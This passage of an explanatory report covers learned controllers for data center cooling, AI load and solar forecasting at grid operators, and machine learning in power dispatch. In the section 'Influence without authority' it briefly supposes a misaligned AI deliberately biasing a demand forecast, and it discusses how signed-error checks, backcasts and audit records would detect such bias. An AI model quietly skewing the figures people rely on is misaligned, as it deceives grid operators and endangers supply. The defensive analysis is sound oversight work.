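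The upper end of the range is less reliable than the lower end. All the percentages use the same two days in May as their baseline. Runs later that week saved 14% to 18%, while the 20% and 21% savings come from late October and November, when the season and the number of units under AI control had changed.

Running for 2,000 hours without a violation does not rule out rare ones. If violations occurred at random at a steady average rate of one every four weeks, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. On the test rig, two rival learned controllers saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. One of them had also trained only on recorded data, so training that way does not by itself make a controller safe to run.

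The controller sends its commands directly to the cooling units, and Zhan and colleagues describe no second layer of checks like the one at Google's sites. They do average each command with the previous four, so a sudden change in the controller's output reaches the fans a fifth at a time over 20 minutes, a delay these air-cooled rooms could tolerate.

### Training in a simulator

Zhan and colleagues argue that controllers trained in simulators have had hardly any success in real data centers, because a good simulator is expensive and still differs from the building it models. Meta's pilot, which began in 2021, is a counterexample.

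Meta gave its controller an easier task, which may explain the difference. Its air-cooled data centers take in outdoor air, filter it, cool or moisten it with a mist of water when necessary, and push it down to the servers with a wall of fans. A building management system keeps the air's temperature, humidity and flow at their setpoints. The learned controller chooses only the airflow setpoint, and the building management system handles the rest.

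Meta's engineers entered the building's geometry, materials and equipment into the simulator, which calculates temperatures, pressures and energy use for a given combination of weather, server load and setpoints. Training starts from situations in the site's real history. The software tries different airflow settings in the simulator, collects the ones with the best reward, and trains the controller to reproduce them. Meta can also train the controller on weather the site has never had and on new buildings without records. Meta describes this as training on "all possible scenarios", which is too strong, because a simulator includes only the effects its builders put in.

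In the pilot, the supply fans used 20% less energy on average and water use fell by 4%. If fan power varies with the cube of speed, cutting it by 20% requires slowing the fans by only about 7%. The water savings come in hot or dry weather, when less airflow means less air to cool or moisten. Meta said temperatures stayed within specification. In August 2026 it said it had since extended the method to the air-cooled data centers in its fleet, but it reported savings only for the pilot.

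A simulator can cover conditions that are missing from a site's records, but its errors may not show until the controller runs in the real building. Whether a controller is developed using records or a simulator, its first real test in an unusual situation takes place on live servers.

### Why dense racks need liquid

Most of Meta's newest AI data centers use liquid cooling, so the airflow controller does not directly apply to them. The switch is due to the heat that AI servers produce. Many facilities from the mid-2010s were built for racks of 5 to 10 kW, according to CUDO Compute's *Designing AI Factories*, while an NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack draws nearly 120 kW.

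If the coolant can warm by 10°C as it passes through a rack, removing 130 kW of heat takes about 11 cubic meters of air per second or about 3.1 liters of water per second.

In the common direct-to-chip design, coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips. It carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, which is a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, and then returns to the servers. A separate water loop on the other side of the heat exchanger takes the heat outdoors. Meta uses a mixture of water and glycol in its server loop and expects it to last up to ten years.

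NVIDIA's Rubin generation has no fans and accepts coolant at up to 45°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026). Outdoor air can often cool liquid that warm without a chiller. These changes remove much of the fan and chiller power from which earlier controllers got their savings, though a controller can still offer a faster response.

### Seconds instead of minutes

The reason speed matters is that a liquid-cooled rack concentrates a great deal of heat in a small amount of coolant. Take the same 130 kW rack with 50 liters of water in its loop, and suppose the water stops moving while the chips keep running at full power. A liter of water weighs about a kilogram and needs 4.19 kJ to warm by 1°C, so the water warms at

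$$\frac{130}{50 \times 4.19} \approx 0.6\ \text{°C per second}$$

The 50 liters of water gain 10°C on average in about 16 seconds. The metal would absorb some of the heat, but the cold plates hold only a small part of the water, and that part would warm much faster than the average.

Pumps rarely stop, but load routinely changes suddenly because thousands of chips start and finish steps of a training job together. In Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026), an engineer describes every rack going from 20% to 100% load almost at once. The rack in this example would jump from 26 kW to 130 kW. If the flow stayed at 3.1 liters per second, the water would leave 10°C warmer than it entered, compared with 2°C at the lower load.

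A PID controller that measures the coolant's temperature responds only after the coolant has warmed. Honeywell Aerospace's *Why AI Infrastructure Is Forcing a Rethink of Thermal Resiliency* points out that pumps, chillers and valves then add more delay because they work at mechanical speed.

### Phaidra's coolant controller

Jim Gao, who started Google's cooling work as a side project, now runs Phaidra, a company that former Google, DeepMind and Trane engineers founded in 2019. Its closed-loop controller for liquid cooling monitors the electrical power going into the racks. Because this power rises before the coolant warms, the controller uses it to change the setpoints of the coolant distribution unit early.

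Phaidra (2026) reports tests on an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models and on racks at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI computing. The tests compared the learned controller with a tuned PID controller during sudden rises in load. Overshoot, the amount by which the coolant exceeded its target temperature, fell by 75% to 80%. Phaidra has published these figures, including one pair from a separate 100 MW deployment:

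| Measure | PID or earlier controls | Phaidra's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Effective delay before responding | 3 to 5 minutes | Under 10 seconds |
| Overshoot in the joint tests | 5 to 6°C | About 1°C |
| Overshoot on the 100 MW cluster | 3 to 5°C | Under 0.5°C |

The overshoot figures for the joint tests are from Phaidra's product page *Liquid Cooling Agent*. Phaidra traces the tests to *AI Agents for Liquid-Cooled AI Factories*, a white paper it wrote with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and the data center developer Applied Digital. All four companies have a commercial interest in the result. Phaidra's summaries do not give the number of load changes tested or how much the results varied.

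The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from machine learning, because Phaidra tested its controller against one that waited for the temperature to change. Reacting to a disturbance before it affects the temperature is an established technique called feed-forward control, and an engineer could write a fixed rule that speeds up the pumps when rack power rises. A test against a PID controller that received the same power signal would show what the learning adds.

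Phaidra said in March 2026 that it and CoreWeave were extending the controllers throughout CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* confirms that the company uses AI agents to manage its cooling but doesn't give the number of sites.

Phaidra first trained the controller in a simulator, as Meta did, but the controller then continues to learn on the live system. Phaidra presents the lack of manual tuning and human intervention as an advantage. Because the controller keeps learning, though, after some months it differs from the one engineers tested at the start.

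### Language models in facility operations

Companies use the word "agent" both for controllers like this one and for software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Phaidra (2026) launched Prism, a language-model agent, in March and announced in September that Aligned Data Centers was deploying it.

In its advisory role, Prism ranks alarms by likely impact, answers technicians' questions about the equipment and drafts end-of-shift reports. In one case Phaidra describes, it identified early signs of trouble in a chiller, and operators then found more than 50 malfunctioning fans.

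Researchers have also let language models control cooling, but in simulation. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate a reinforcement learning controller on a simulated version of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The language model can choose coolant settings and generate written explanations for them, which the team hopes will help operators trust it. However, the original controller produced no explanations to learn from, so the language model's explanations may sound plausible without describing the real cause of an action.

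In *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward function in advance but doesn't control the equipment directly, because its errors could lead to risky actions. A second network then generates a controller to suit the current servers and temperature limits. In a 40-day simulation in which those requirements changed twice, violations stayed near zero. Controllers that needed several days of retraining exceeded their limits by up to 4°C while they were being retrained.

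Generating a controller instantly also removes the time engineers would otherwise have to examine it. Zhan and colleagues used that time to inspect their controller's proposed actions before connecting it to the cooling units.

### What takes over when the controller stops

A coolant distribution unit can run without a learned controller. The manual for one of Vertiv's models describes built-in automatic operation, PID temperature control and alarms. A short profile of Phaidra on the website Yespress mentions a manual override and an automatic return to the original controls if the connection fails. The profile is weak evidence for a safety feature, but the arrangement would resemble the backup rules among Google's eight safeguards.

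Returning to the original controls also brings back their slower response. Operators can allow for this by keeping the coolant colder than necessary, but Phaidra promotes its controller partly as a way to avoid that. Suppose the coolant must not exceed 45°C. A PID controller that overshoots by 6°C can aim for 39°C at most, while a learned controller that overshoots by 1°C can aim for 44°C, which saves cooling energy. If the learned controller then fails and the PID controller takes over at 44°C, the next jump in load could take the coolant to 50°C.

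A safe handover would therefore have to lower the coolant temperature too, or limit the computing load until the coolant has cooled. Phaidra also advertises that sites can build less cooling equipment. After the controller fails, an operator can restore a colder setpoint only if the plant has enough cooling capacity to reach it.

The chips slow themselves down when they get too hot, as a last layer of protection. This is ordinary automation that works without the facility's software or staff. A failed cooling controller is therefore more likely to cause lost computing time than destroyed servers.

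People are too slow to correct a mistake during a sudden rise in load, but they can set the limits in advance, decide how much margin to keep, and rehearse the handover. They also need to notice slow deterioration, which good control can hide. Mainali (2026), in *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System*, warns that component temperatures can remain stable while a cooling system approaches failure. For example, a pump can work harder to push coolant through a clogging filter until it has no reserve left. Staff have to watch how hard the pumps and valves are working as well as the temperature. They have little experience to draw on because, according to Data Center Post, coolant distribution units lack the decades of operating history that electrical switchgear has.

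Manual control has its own risks. Li and colleagues cite an October 2023 incident at an Equinix data center in Singapore, where a manual error during a planned cooling upgrade caused overheating and disrupted banking services.

CoreWeave has developed a software-controlled coolant valve for each rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system. Higher-level software can use the valve to isolate a rack or carry out an emergency shutdown without manual intervention, and a separate rack manager controls both valves and power functions. CoreWeave does not describe these devices as learned models. Closing the valve on a rack at full load would give its chips only seconds to slow down or stop, so access to the cooling controls can be enough to shut down the rack.

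## Forecasting demand, wind and solar output

A forecast of electricity demand, which engineers call a load forecast, provides numbers that people and other software act on, but it does not directly control equipment such as valves or breakers. Electric utilities began using neural networks to produce these forecasts in the 1990s, two decades before a learned model ran a Google cooling plant.

### What goes in and what comes out

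ERCOT makes two load forecasts for daily operations, according to Woodfin and Billo (2024) in *Board Education*. One predicts load in megawatts for each hour of the next seven days, and ERCOT updates it every hour. The other covers the next two hours in five-minute steps.

Weather is the main input to a demand forecast. ERCOT uses data from 49 weather stations, including temperature, wind speed, cloud cover and sunshine. It also uses the calendar, because people use electricity differently on Sundays and holidays. The remaining input is recent demand, which helps most over short periods because demand five minutes from now will be close to demand now. *Load Forecasting Overview* (Opheim, 2019) shows that ERCOT's hour-ahead models used recent demand but its day-ahead models did not.

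The weather input is itself a forecast. ERCOT was using seven weather forecasts in June 2024 and had contracted for more, to reach 14.

Grid operators also forecast wind and solar output, because other plants have to supply the remaining demand, called the net load. Below a wind turbine's maximum output, its power rises with roughly the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast that overestimates wind speed by 10% overestimates power by about 33%.

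Suppose a grid expects 50 GW of demand and 30 GW from wind and solar, which leaves 20 GW for other plants to supply. If demand is 2% higher than forecast and wind and solar output is 10% lower, the other plants have to produce 4 GW more than planned, an increase of a fifth. Those proportions are realistic for Texas, where solar farms alone reached 34.5 GW in May 2026, according to Butler (2026) in *ERCOT Operations*.

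### Regression, neural networks and combinations

The traditional forecasting method is regression. An engineer chooses the form of an equation, and a computer finds the coefficients that best fit past demand. A simple equation for a city with electric heating and air conditioning might be

$$\text{load} = a + b\,\max(0,\,18-T) + c\,\max(0,\,T-18) + d\,W$$

where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius and *W* is 1 at weekends and 0 otherwise. Demand rises by *b* for each degree below 18 and by *c* for each degree above it. Anyone can read these coefficients and see whether they make sense. But the engineer has to think of every effect beforehand, such as wind making a cold day more expensive to heat.

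A basic neural network replaces the engineer's terms with a sum of identical curves:

$$\text{load} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, S(w_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

Here *x* is the whole list of inputs and *S* is an S-shaped curve. Each term takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through *S*, and training sets the weights. With enough terms, the sum can fit curved relationships and interactions that nobody specified. *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* (McMenamin and Monforte, 1998) introduced the method to energy economists as a flexible nonlinear equation that they could fit with nonlinear least squares. Unlike regression coefficients, the weights have no individual meaning.

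Many operators combine several forecasts because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In 2024, ERCOT took the average of six forecasts. Four came from the same model and differed only in the weather forecast they used, so a flaw in that model would have affected all four. Two of the four deliberately used the most extreme weather forecasts available, one for the next day and one for four or more days ahead.

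A learned model can also combine forecasts. In *LAF-Net*, Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues (2026) tested one at the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs a large grid in the central United States and buys forecasts from two vendors. Their network learns from each vendor's past errors. For each hour of the next day, it takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, then applies a limited correction. If the vendors forecast 70 GW and 72 GW, for example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would give 71.5 GW before the correction.

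In a test on 27 days in March 2025, the network's average error was 1.47%, compared with 2.35% for the better vendor. In a second test, on data from July and August, the average error fell from 3,120 MW to 1,101 MW. Jiang and colleagues call this a 61% reduction, although it works out to 65%. They present the network as ready for deployment but report no use in the control room.

### What a 2% error does

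These percentages are values of the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{A_t}$$

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the hourly forecast errors over *n* hours. Each hour's error is the absolute difference between actual demand *A* and forecast demand *F*, as a percentage of actual demand. According to S&P Global (2023), grid operators usually aim for a MAPE of no more than 3%.

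When demand is 80 GW, a little below the Texas record, a 2% forecast error is 1.6 GW, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. It equals the peak-hour demand of about 400,000 homes, by ERCOT's rule of thumb that a megawatt serves about 250 homes.

Suppose demand at 8 a.m. tomorrow will be 80 GW, but today's forecast is 78.4 GW. The unit commitment software selects enough plants for 78.4 GW plus a 3 GW reserve, which is spare capacity that can produce at short notice. Some plants needed in the morning stay off, and a large steam plant can take many hours to heat up. Staff may notice overnight that the forecast is rising and start faster plants, such as gas turbines. If they don't, meeting demand at 8 a.m. will use 1.6 GW of the reserve and leave 1.4 GW. If a 1.5 GW reactor then failed, the remaining reserve would be too small to replace it, and the operator would have to import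 power, ask customers to use less or, as a last resort, disconnect some of them.

A demand forecast that is 1.6 GW too high wastes fuel by running plants that aren't needed, but a forecast that is too low is usually worse. An ERCOT spokesperson told S&P Global that its "conservative approach" puts the day-ahead forecast above actual demand on most days. ERCOT also adjusts its reserves when staff identify, two days ahead, a day with an unusually uncertain forecast.

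PJM made a much larger error for the cold morning of December 24, 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott. Early the previous morning, it forecast demand of 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. on the 24th. Sotkiewicz, in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, puts this 8.62% too low, a gap of more than 10 GW. Meanwhile, 23% of PJM's generation failed, as Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reports, and PJM asked customers to use less power. Companies that manage such reductions had told PJM they could cut 7,400 MW that day but delivered about 2,400 MW, according to Utility Dive. The low forecast added to the strain on the grid, but the plant failures would have strained it even if the forecast had been perfect.

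### Who selects the forecast in Texas

ERCOT's operators chose the active forecast from seven models, according to Opheim's 2019 presentation, and picked one of ERCOT's own models over 90% of the time. The average day-ahead error fell from 2.9% in 2015 to 2.4% in 2018, and ERCOT expanded from 20 to 46 weather stations around 2017. The error figures are for the active forecast, so they reflect the operators' choices as well as the models' accuracy.

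Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2003* (2025), in force since December 5, 2025, a control room operator still reviews the forecasts and selects one for the next day. If the forecasts differ widely and it is unclear which is right, the operator calls the forecasting specialists. The operator also adjusts the forecast during the day when necessary, and can decline a plant start that the software recommends if the decision can wait.

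ERCOT uses a separate tool to forecast demand from large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. The tool averages the forecasts of seven learned models, which ERCOT retrains every day on the previous ten days of data. Staff see the results on an internal website, and ERCOT does not describe operators correcting them. Over a typical week the error was 6.62%, but in the early evening it was 16.01%, or 449 MW.

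The evening figure of 16% may understate the error. Dividing each of ERCOT's errors in megawatts by its percentage gives the same base of about 2,800 MW for the morning, the evening and the whole week. ERCOT therefore seems to have divided by a fixed amount, whereas MAPE divides by the load in each hour. If these customers drew less than 2,800 MW in the evening, the error was more than 16% of their load.

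### Solar forecasts in Britain's control room

In 2021, Britain's grid operator, then called National Grid ESO and now the National Energy System Operator (NESO), began a project with the nonprofit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output over the next few hours (National Grid ESO, 2021). Weather models update only every few hours and can miss fast-moving clouds. Open Climate Fix's system adds live satellite images (The Energyst, *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save 30m*).

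The control room received the first operational version in December 2022. NESO's *Innovation in Action* reports that the project's best national forecasts up to two hours ahead had an average error of 233 MW, 64% lower than the 650 MW of the operator's existing forecasts. For forecasts zero to eight hours ahead, NESO's *PV Nowcasting* reports an improvement of just over 40%. It also reports that the service is available over 99.5% of the time. That allows up to 44 hours of downtime a year, so the control room needs a backup forecast.

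By November 2025 the tool, called Quartz Solar, was part of daily operations. Control room staff use it to help decide how much reserve to buy, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025). It displays its forecasts as charts and a map. Neither NESO nor Open Climate Fix describes staff editing the forecasts, so the staff's control is over how they use them. Open Climate Fix, the tool's developer, estimates the savings at £30 million a year in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*. That estimate depends on how much reserve NESO would otherwise have bought, which is harder to establish than the forecast error.

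### Santee Cooper and Google

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use WeatherNext 2, Google's learned weather model, for load forecasting. According to Google Cloud (2026), the model can generate hundreds of possible weather scenarios in under a minute, for up to 15 days ahead. Google is helping the utility build a custom version that accounts for the local climate around two large artificial lakes.

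Tami Wilson, the utility's chief financial officer, said that a one-degree error in forecast temperature can shift demand by about 100 MW and cost up to $100,000 an hour on the coldest days. That is $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Google says the target is to save up to $3 million a year, equal to avoiding 30 such hours. Neither company has published measured savings or forecast errors.

AI forecasts may be most useful for looking several days ahead, rather than for planning the next day. Raiford Smith of Google Cloud said that conventional, physics-based weather models do "a pretty good job" for the first 24 to 48 hours, the period that matters most for choosing which power plants will run the next day.

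Google says the tools will replace manual forecasting. According to Utility Dive, Wilson told reporters that human operators would remain accountable and manage risk. Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* quotes Wilson on keeping a "human in the loop." Neither account specifies whether a person will select or correct the load forecast each day.

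### Weather outside the records

Forecasts for several US grids were too low during the December 2022 storm, for reasons that S&P Global collected from their operators.

| Grid operator | Peak forecast too low by | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 8% on December 22 | The cold was deeper and arrived faster than the weather models predicted |
| MISO (central US) | 5.5% on December 23 | No earlier December day in its data came close to the expected temperatures |
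| PJM (eastern US) | 8% and 9% on December 23 and 24 | A record temperature drop coincided with a holiday and a weekend |
| Southwest Power Pool (central US) | 9% | It had too little data on extreme wind chill |

S&P Global also reports that PJM's demand peaked at roughly 140,500 MW on December 23, against a forecast of 127,000 MW. That would be an error of nearly 10%, so at least one of its PJM figures is wrong.

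*A Perfect Storm of Uncertainty*, by Itron, whose software many grid operators use, explains the difficulty with an example in which temperatures before the storm ranged from about 12 to 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Demand kept rising when it got colder than that, but nobody had known beforehand whether it would or whether it would level off once every heater was running continuously.

The form of the model matters in such conditions. The regression equation above and a network of S-shaped curves might fit equally well within the range of the data, but as the temperature falls, the regression continues in a straight line while the network eventually flattens out. Christmas also fell on a Sunday, which happens about one year in seven, so a model trained on only a few years may have no example of it.

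After a software upgrade on December 6, ERCOT's main forecasts counted the holiday reduction in demand twice. Staff noticed the error in the days before the storm and switched to a backup system. That system relied on a single weather provider, and Opheim said it made larger errors than the main system would have. Itron, which supplied the main system, denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had not had time to test the upgrade thoroughly.

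Forecasts can also be too high in extreme weather. Before a storm in January 2026, ERCOT expected a peak of 83,804 MW on January 26, according to S&P Global. Potomac Economics' *Nodal Monthly Report* (2026) lists the month's highest load as 75,879 MW, so the forecast was at least 7.9 GW too high. ERCOT (2026) attributes the difference partly to weather, including more cloud. PJM's demand on January 27 was also below forecast, and a spokesperson told S&P Global that milder weather and closed schools were responsible.

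### Rooftop panels and data centers

The grid operator's meters record only the power that customers draw from the grid. They don't record the power a household uses from its own rooftop panels, so that power looks like lower demand.

Growth in rooftop solar can make a demand forecast wrong on sunny days. Suppose a town always consumes 500 MW at noon and its panels produce 100 MW in full sun. The grid supplies 400 MW on sunny days and 500 MW on cloudy days, so a model trained on those records learns that sunshine lowers demand on the grid by 100 MW. If the number of panels then doubles, the grid supplies only 300 MW on a sunny day, but the model still forecasts 400 MW. The error is harder to notice because the forecasts for cloudy days remain right. In its 2019 long-term forecast, ERCOT assumed that generation behind customers' meters would have the same effect as in the past. It has since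 published an estimate of rooftop solar's effect on the summer peak. A separate solar forecast also helps, provided someone keeps the count of panels up to date.

Data center demand is harder to forecast because it depends on business decisions as well as the weather. In May 2026 ERCOT was tracking requests to connect about 438 GW of large loads, around 89% of them data centers, which is five times the highest demand Texas had ever recorded. Many of these projects may never be built, and forecasters cannot tell from past demand which ones will be. Demand is already growing, though. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that for six weeks from late July 2026, ERCOT's weekly average peak loads exceeded a record from 2023.

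Existing sites can also change how they use power. Woodfin and Billo note that some large customers cut their use when prices are high, that each follows its own decision rules, and that those rules change. Retraining every day on ten days of data, as ERCOT's tool does, lets the model adjust quickly to a new pattern, but it also discards what the model learned from last winter's data.

### Influence without authority

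Unit commitment software builds a schedule from a demand forecast, and operators can change it. But a schedule built from a wrong forecast still looks sensible, and people tend to accept a computer's figure when they have no particular reason to doubt it. Whoever or whatever sets the forecast therefore influences how many plants run and how much reserve capacity is left.

Customers also change their demand in response to forecasts. ERCOT generally leaves voluntary cuts out of its published forecast so that the companies that control those cuts can see when the grid needs them. If ERCOT forecasts 86 GW and customers respond by cutting 3 GW, demand is 83 GW and the forecast counts as 3.6% too high, even though it served its purpose. ERCOT is also developing software to issue curtailment instructions to large loads when it projects tight conditions. A forecast that is too low could delay those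 instructions, and one that is too high could trigger them unnecessarily.

The forecast biases that grid operators have documented come from ordinary causes, such as old models and missing data. A misaligned AI or an intruder that deliberately shifted a forecast would produce the same kind of error, so the same checks apply.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is a poor check on forecasts because it ignores the direction of errors. If a forecast's errors are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2%, its MAPE is about 1.6%. Lowering every forecast by 1% of demand, or 800 MW on an 80 GW grid, raises the MAPE only to about 1.8%. Averages also hide the worst days. PJM's average hourly error for December 2022 was 2.08%, despite the storm that month (Chen 2023, *System Operations Report*).

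Averaging forecast errors with their signs reveals a constant bias. At MISO, both vendors had average absolute errors of about 2.4% at the daily peak, within the usual target. Jiang and colleagues kept the signs and found that the two forecasts were too low at that hour by about 1,700 MW and 1,790 MW on average, with almost all of the error in that direction.

ERCOT's *Load Forecast* page includes the average error, how often the forecast was too high or too low, and a monthly backcast. ERCOT makes the backcast by rerunning the current model with the actual weather. If the backcast is accurate and the original forecast was not, the weather input was at fault. ERCOT also publishes every model's forecast and marks the one in use, so outsiders can compare the operators' choice with the alternatives.

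Outside companies also check grid operators' demand forecasts for errors. In 2019 a group of Texas power companies asked ERCOT to stop using two old models that, they wrote, "chronically overstate" demand (ERCOT, *Load Forecast Model Transparency*, 2019). The companies had a financial stake, because a high forecast brings more plants online and tends to lower prices, but anyone could test their claim against metered demand. Companies that sell rival forecasts also have an incentive to find errors. Enverus reported a day-ahead error of 1.83% for its own PJM forecast during one week in late January 2026, against 3.89% for PJM's. One week chosen by a vendor doesn't establish which forecast is better, but a persistent gap would give PJM a reason to investigate.

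A bias that appears only in rare conditions could go undetected by all these checks for years. If daily forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2%, it takes about 16 independent days to distinguish a constant bias of 1% from chance. If the bias affects only the five coldest mornings of each year, collecting 16 examples takes more than three years, and the operator may have replaced the model by then. Testing the model on invented cold days would help, although engineers would have to judge what demand should be on those days.

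Investigators also need a record of what the software used. One expert says in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. On September 17, 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. The order's definition of AI, quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, includes systems that make predictions "influencing real or virtual environments," so it covers load forecasting systems that control no equipment.

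## Choosing which power plants run: AI in dispatch and the control room

With a demand forecast in hand, a grid operator still has to decide which plants will supply the power and how much each will produce. Engineers call the standard method economic dispatch. Software looks for the cheapest set of plant outputs that meets demand without exceeding what any plant can produce or any line can carry:

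$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i c_i\, g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = D, \quad 0 \le g_i \le G_i, \quad |f_\ell(g)| \le F_\ell$$

Plant *i* produces *g*ᵢ megawatts, up to a maximum of *G*ᵢ, at a cost of *c*ᵢ per megawatt-hour. *D* is demand. Together, the plants' outputs cause a flow *f* on each line ℓ, which must stay within that line's limit *F*.

Suppose demand is 900 MW and there are two 600 MW plants, one costing $20 per megawatt-hour and the other $50. The software runs the cheap plant at full output and takes the remaining 300 MW from the expensive one. If the cheap plant's power has to cross a line that can carry only 500 MW, the expensive plant must produce 100 MW more.

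| Case | Cheap plant | Expensive plant | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 600 MW × $20 = $12,000 | 300 MW × $50 = $15,000 | $27,000 |
| Line carries at most 500 MW | 500 MW × $20 = $10,000 | 400 MW × $50 = $20,000 | $30,000 |

The line limit costs $3,000 an hour. Each extra megawatt the line could carry would save $30 an hour by replacing power that costs $50 a megawatt-hour with power that costs $20.

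Grid operators have automated this calculation for decades without machine learning. The simple form above is a linear program, which has had a standard algorithm since 1947. The algorithm either finds the cheapest permitted answer or shows that no answer satisfies all the limits. Unit commitment is harder because each plant is either on or off, and 100 plants allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, for every hour. Conventional software rules out most combinations in bulk and can put an upper limit on how much more its schedule costs than the cheapest possible one.

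Dispatch software also needs an accurate picture of the grid, but the measurements are often incomplete or contradictory. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a line that appears to carry 58 MW although the breakers connecting it appear open. A program called a state estimator reconciles such readings. It typically takes less than 60 seconds, solves about 99.9% of cases, and has worked for several decades without machine learning.

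Next, contingency analysis simulates the failure of individual lines and plants to find what would overload. Many line limits come from this step. Two parallel lines that can carry 500 MW each could deliver 1,000 MW together, but losing one would then overload the other. The operator therefore limits their combined flow to 500 MW, as in the example.

A learned model added to this chain has to improve on software that already works well. Researchers mostly propose using such models to speed up the process or to help with the parts that people still do by hand.

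### Imitating the optimizer

Five minutes is enough to solve one dispatch problem, but operators would also like to test many scenarios for the next few hours. For studies of equipment outages, Kroposki gives a goal of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, or 1.8 seconds each. The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, so they take longer to solve than the simple version above.

One shortcut is to solve many cases with conventional software and train a neural network to reproduce the answers. The slow computing happens in advance, so the network can produce plant outputs for a new level of demand almost immediately.

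But those outputs are only approximately right. In the two-plant example, a network might output 503 MW and 394 MW instead of 500 and 400. Both numbers are within 2% of the correct ones, which would be excellent for a forecast, but this dispatch would overload the line by 3 MW and leave supply 3 MW short of demand.

A safer design has the neural network predict only which limits will be reached. Here it would predict that the line will be full, which means the cheap plant must produce 500 MW and the expensive one the remaining 400 MW. Conventional software can then check that this breaks no limit and that no cheaper answer exists. If the prediction is wrong, the software takes seconds longer but still finds the right answer, so operators don't have to trust the network to keep lines from overloading.

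Reinforcement learning is another approach, with low cost as the reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts these methods by how they treat limits. Some only penalize violations, as the Tsinghua cooling controller did. Others limit an average over time. For example, if voltage should stay within 5% of its normal value, a controller that runs it 8% too high for one hour and 2% too high for the next three meets the limit on average, with a deviation of 3.5%, even though the equipment had to withstand 8% for an hour.

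Stricter methods correct each action before it takes effect, for instance by replacing 503 MW with the nearest permitted value, 500 MW. This works well for limits on the action itself. But enforcing limits on its effects, such as the voltage at a distant substation, depends on an accurate model, as it did for BCOOLER's limits on sensor readings.

Su and colleagues found that researchers rarely use real equipment for training, and that they do so mainly in low-risk applications such as building energy management. Work on power grids mostly uses simulations. If a grid operator put a learned approximation inside its dispatch software, it would gain that software's authority to send setpoints to power plants.

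### Screening possible failures

Contingency analysis also involves too many possible cases to simulate them all. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 model of the western North American grid with 11,006 lines. Simulating the loss of each line takes 11,006 runs, which is manageable, but simulating the loss of every possible pair takes about 60.6 million. At 1,000 runs a second, that would take nearly 17 hours, and the grid would have changed long before the simulations finished.

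Engineers have traditionally shortened the list with simplified formulas and their own experience. A machine-learning model trained on failures that engineers have already simulated can also shorten it by scoring how dangerous each pair is. Conventional software then examines only the highest-scoring pairs.

Used this way, the model has no authority over equipment, but it determines which dangers the operators hear about. If 200 pairs are dangerous and the model catches 99% of them, two go unexamined. Spot checks would probably miss them, since a random sample of 100,000 pairs would have only about a 0.3% chance of including either one. It is safer to keep simulating every single-line failure in full and use the model only to add pairs to the list, so that operators see at least everything they saw before.

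Overlooking a possible failure can also appear to save money. If screening missed the loss of one of the two parallel lines in the example, the dispatch software would run the cheap plant at 600 MW, and the hourly cost would fall by $3,000. Each line would carry 300 MW, well within its limit, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 600 MW and would be overloaded.

### Rerouting power in competitions

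Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line without changing any plant's output. Electricity divides between parallel paths according to their impedance, or opposition to current. If two paths with impedances of 1 and 3 share 100 MW, the first carries 75 MW and the second 25 MW. At many substations, operators can change the paths by moving a line from one busbar (a conductor that joins several circuits) to another. If that raised the first path's impedance to 3, each path would carry 50 MW. Switching burns no fuel, and in the two-plant example, an arrangement that safely let all 600 MW of cheap power through would save $3,000 an hour.

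The problem is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. A small test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators has 56 connections, because each line has two ends. If every connection can use either of two busbars, the grid has 2⁴² distinct arrangements, or about 4.4 trillion, before counting those in which operators disconnect lines.

RTE, the French transmission grid operator, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) to attract researchers to this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that a learning program cannot practice on a real grid, because it learns partly from its mistakes. Competitors therefore train their programs on a simulated grid.

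The first competition began in May 2019, lasted six weeks and used the 14-substation grid. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), each program ran the grid for several simulated days in five-minute steps. It earned points for keeping spare capacity on the lines and scored zero if the network failed. The organizers based the final ranking on ten secret scenarios. All the leading entries beat simple baselines, and those using reinforcement learning did best.

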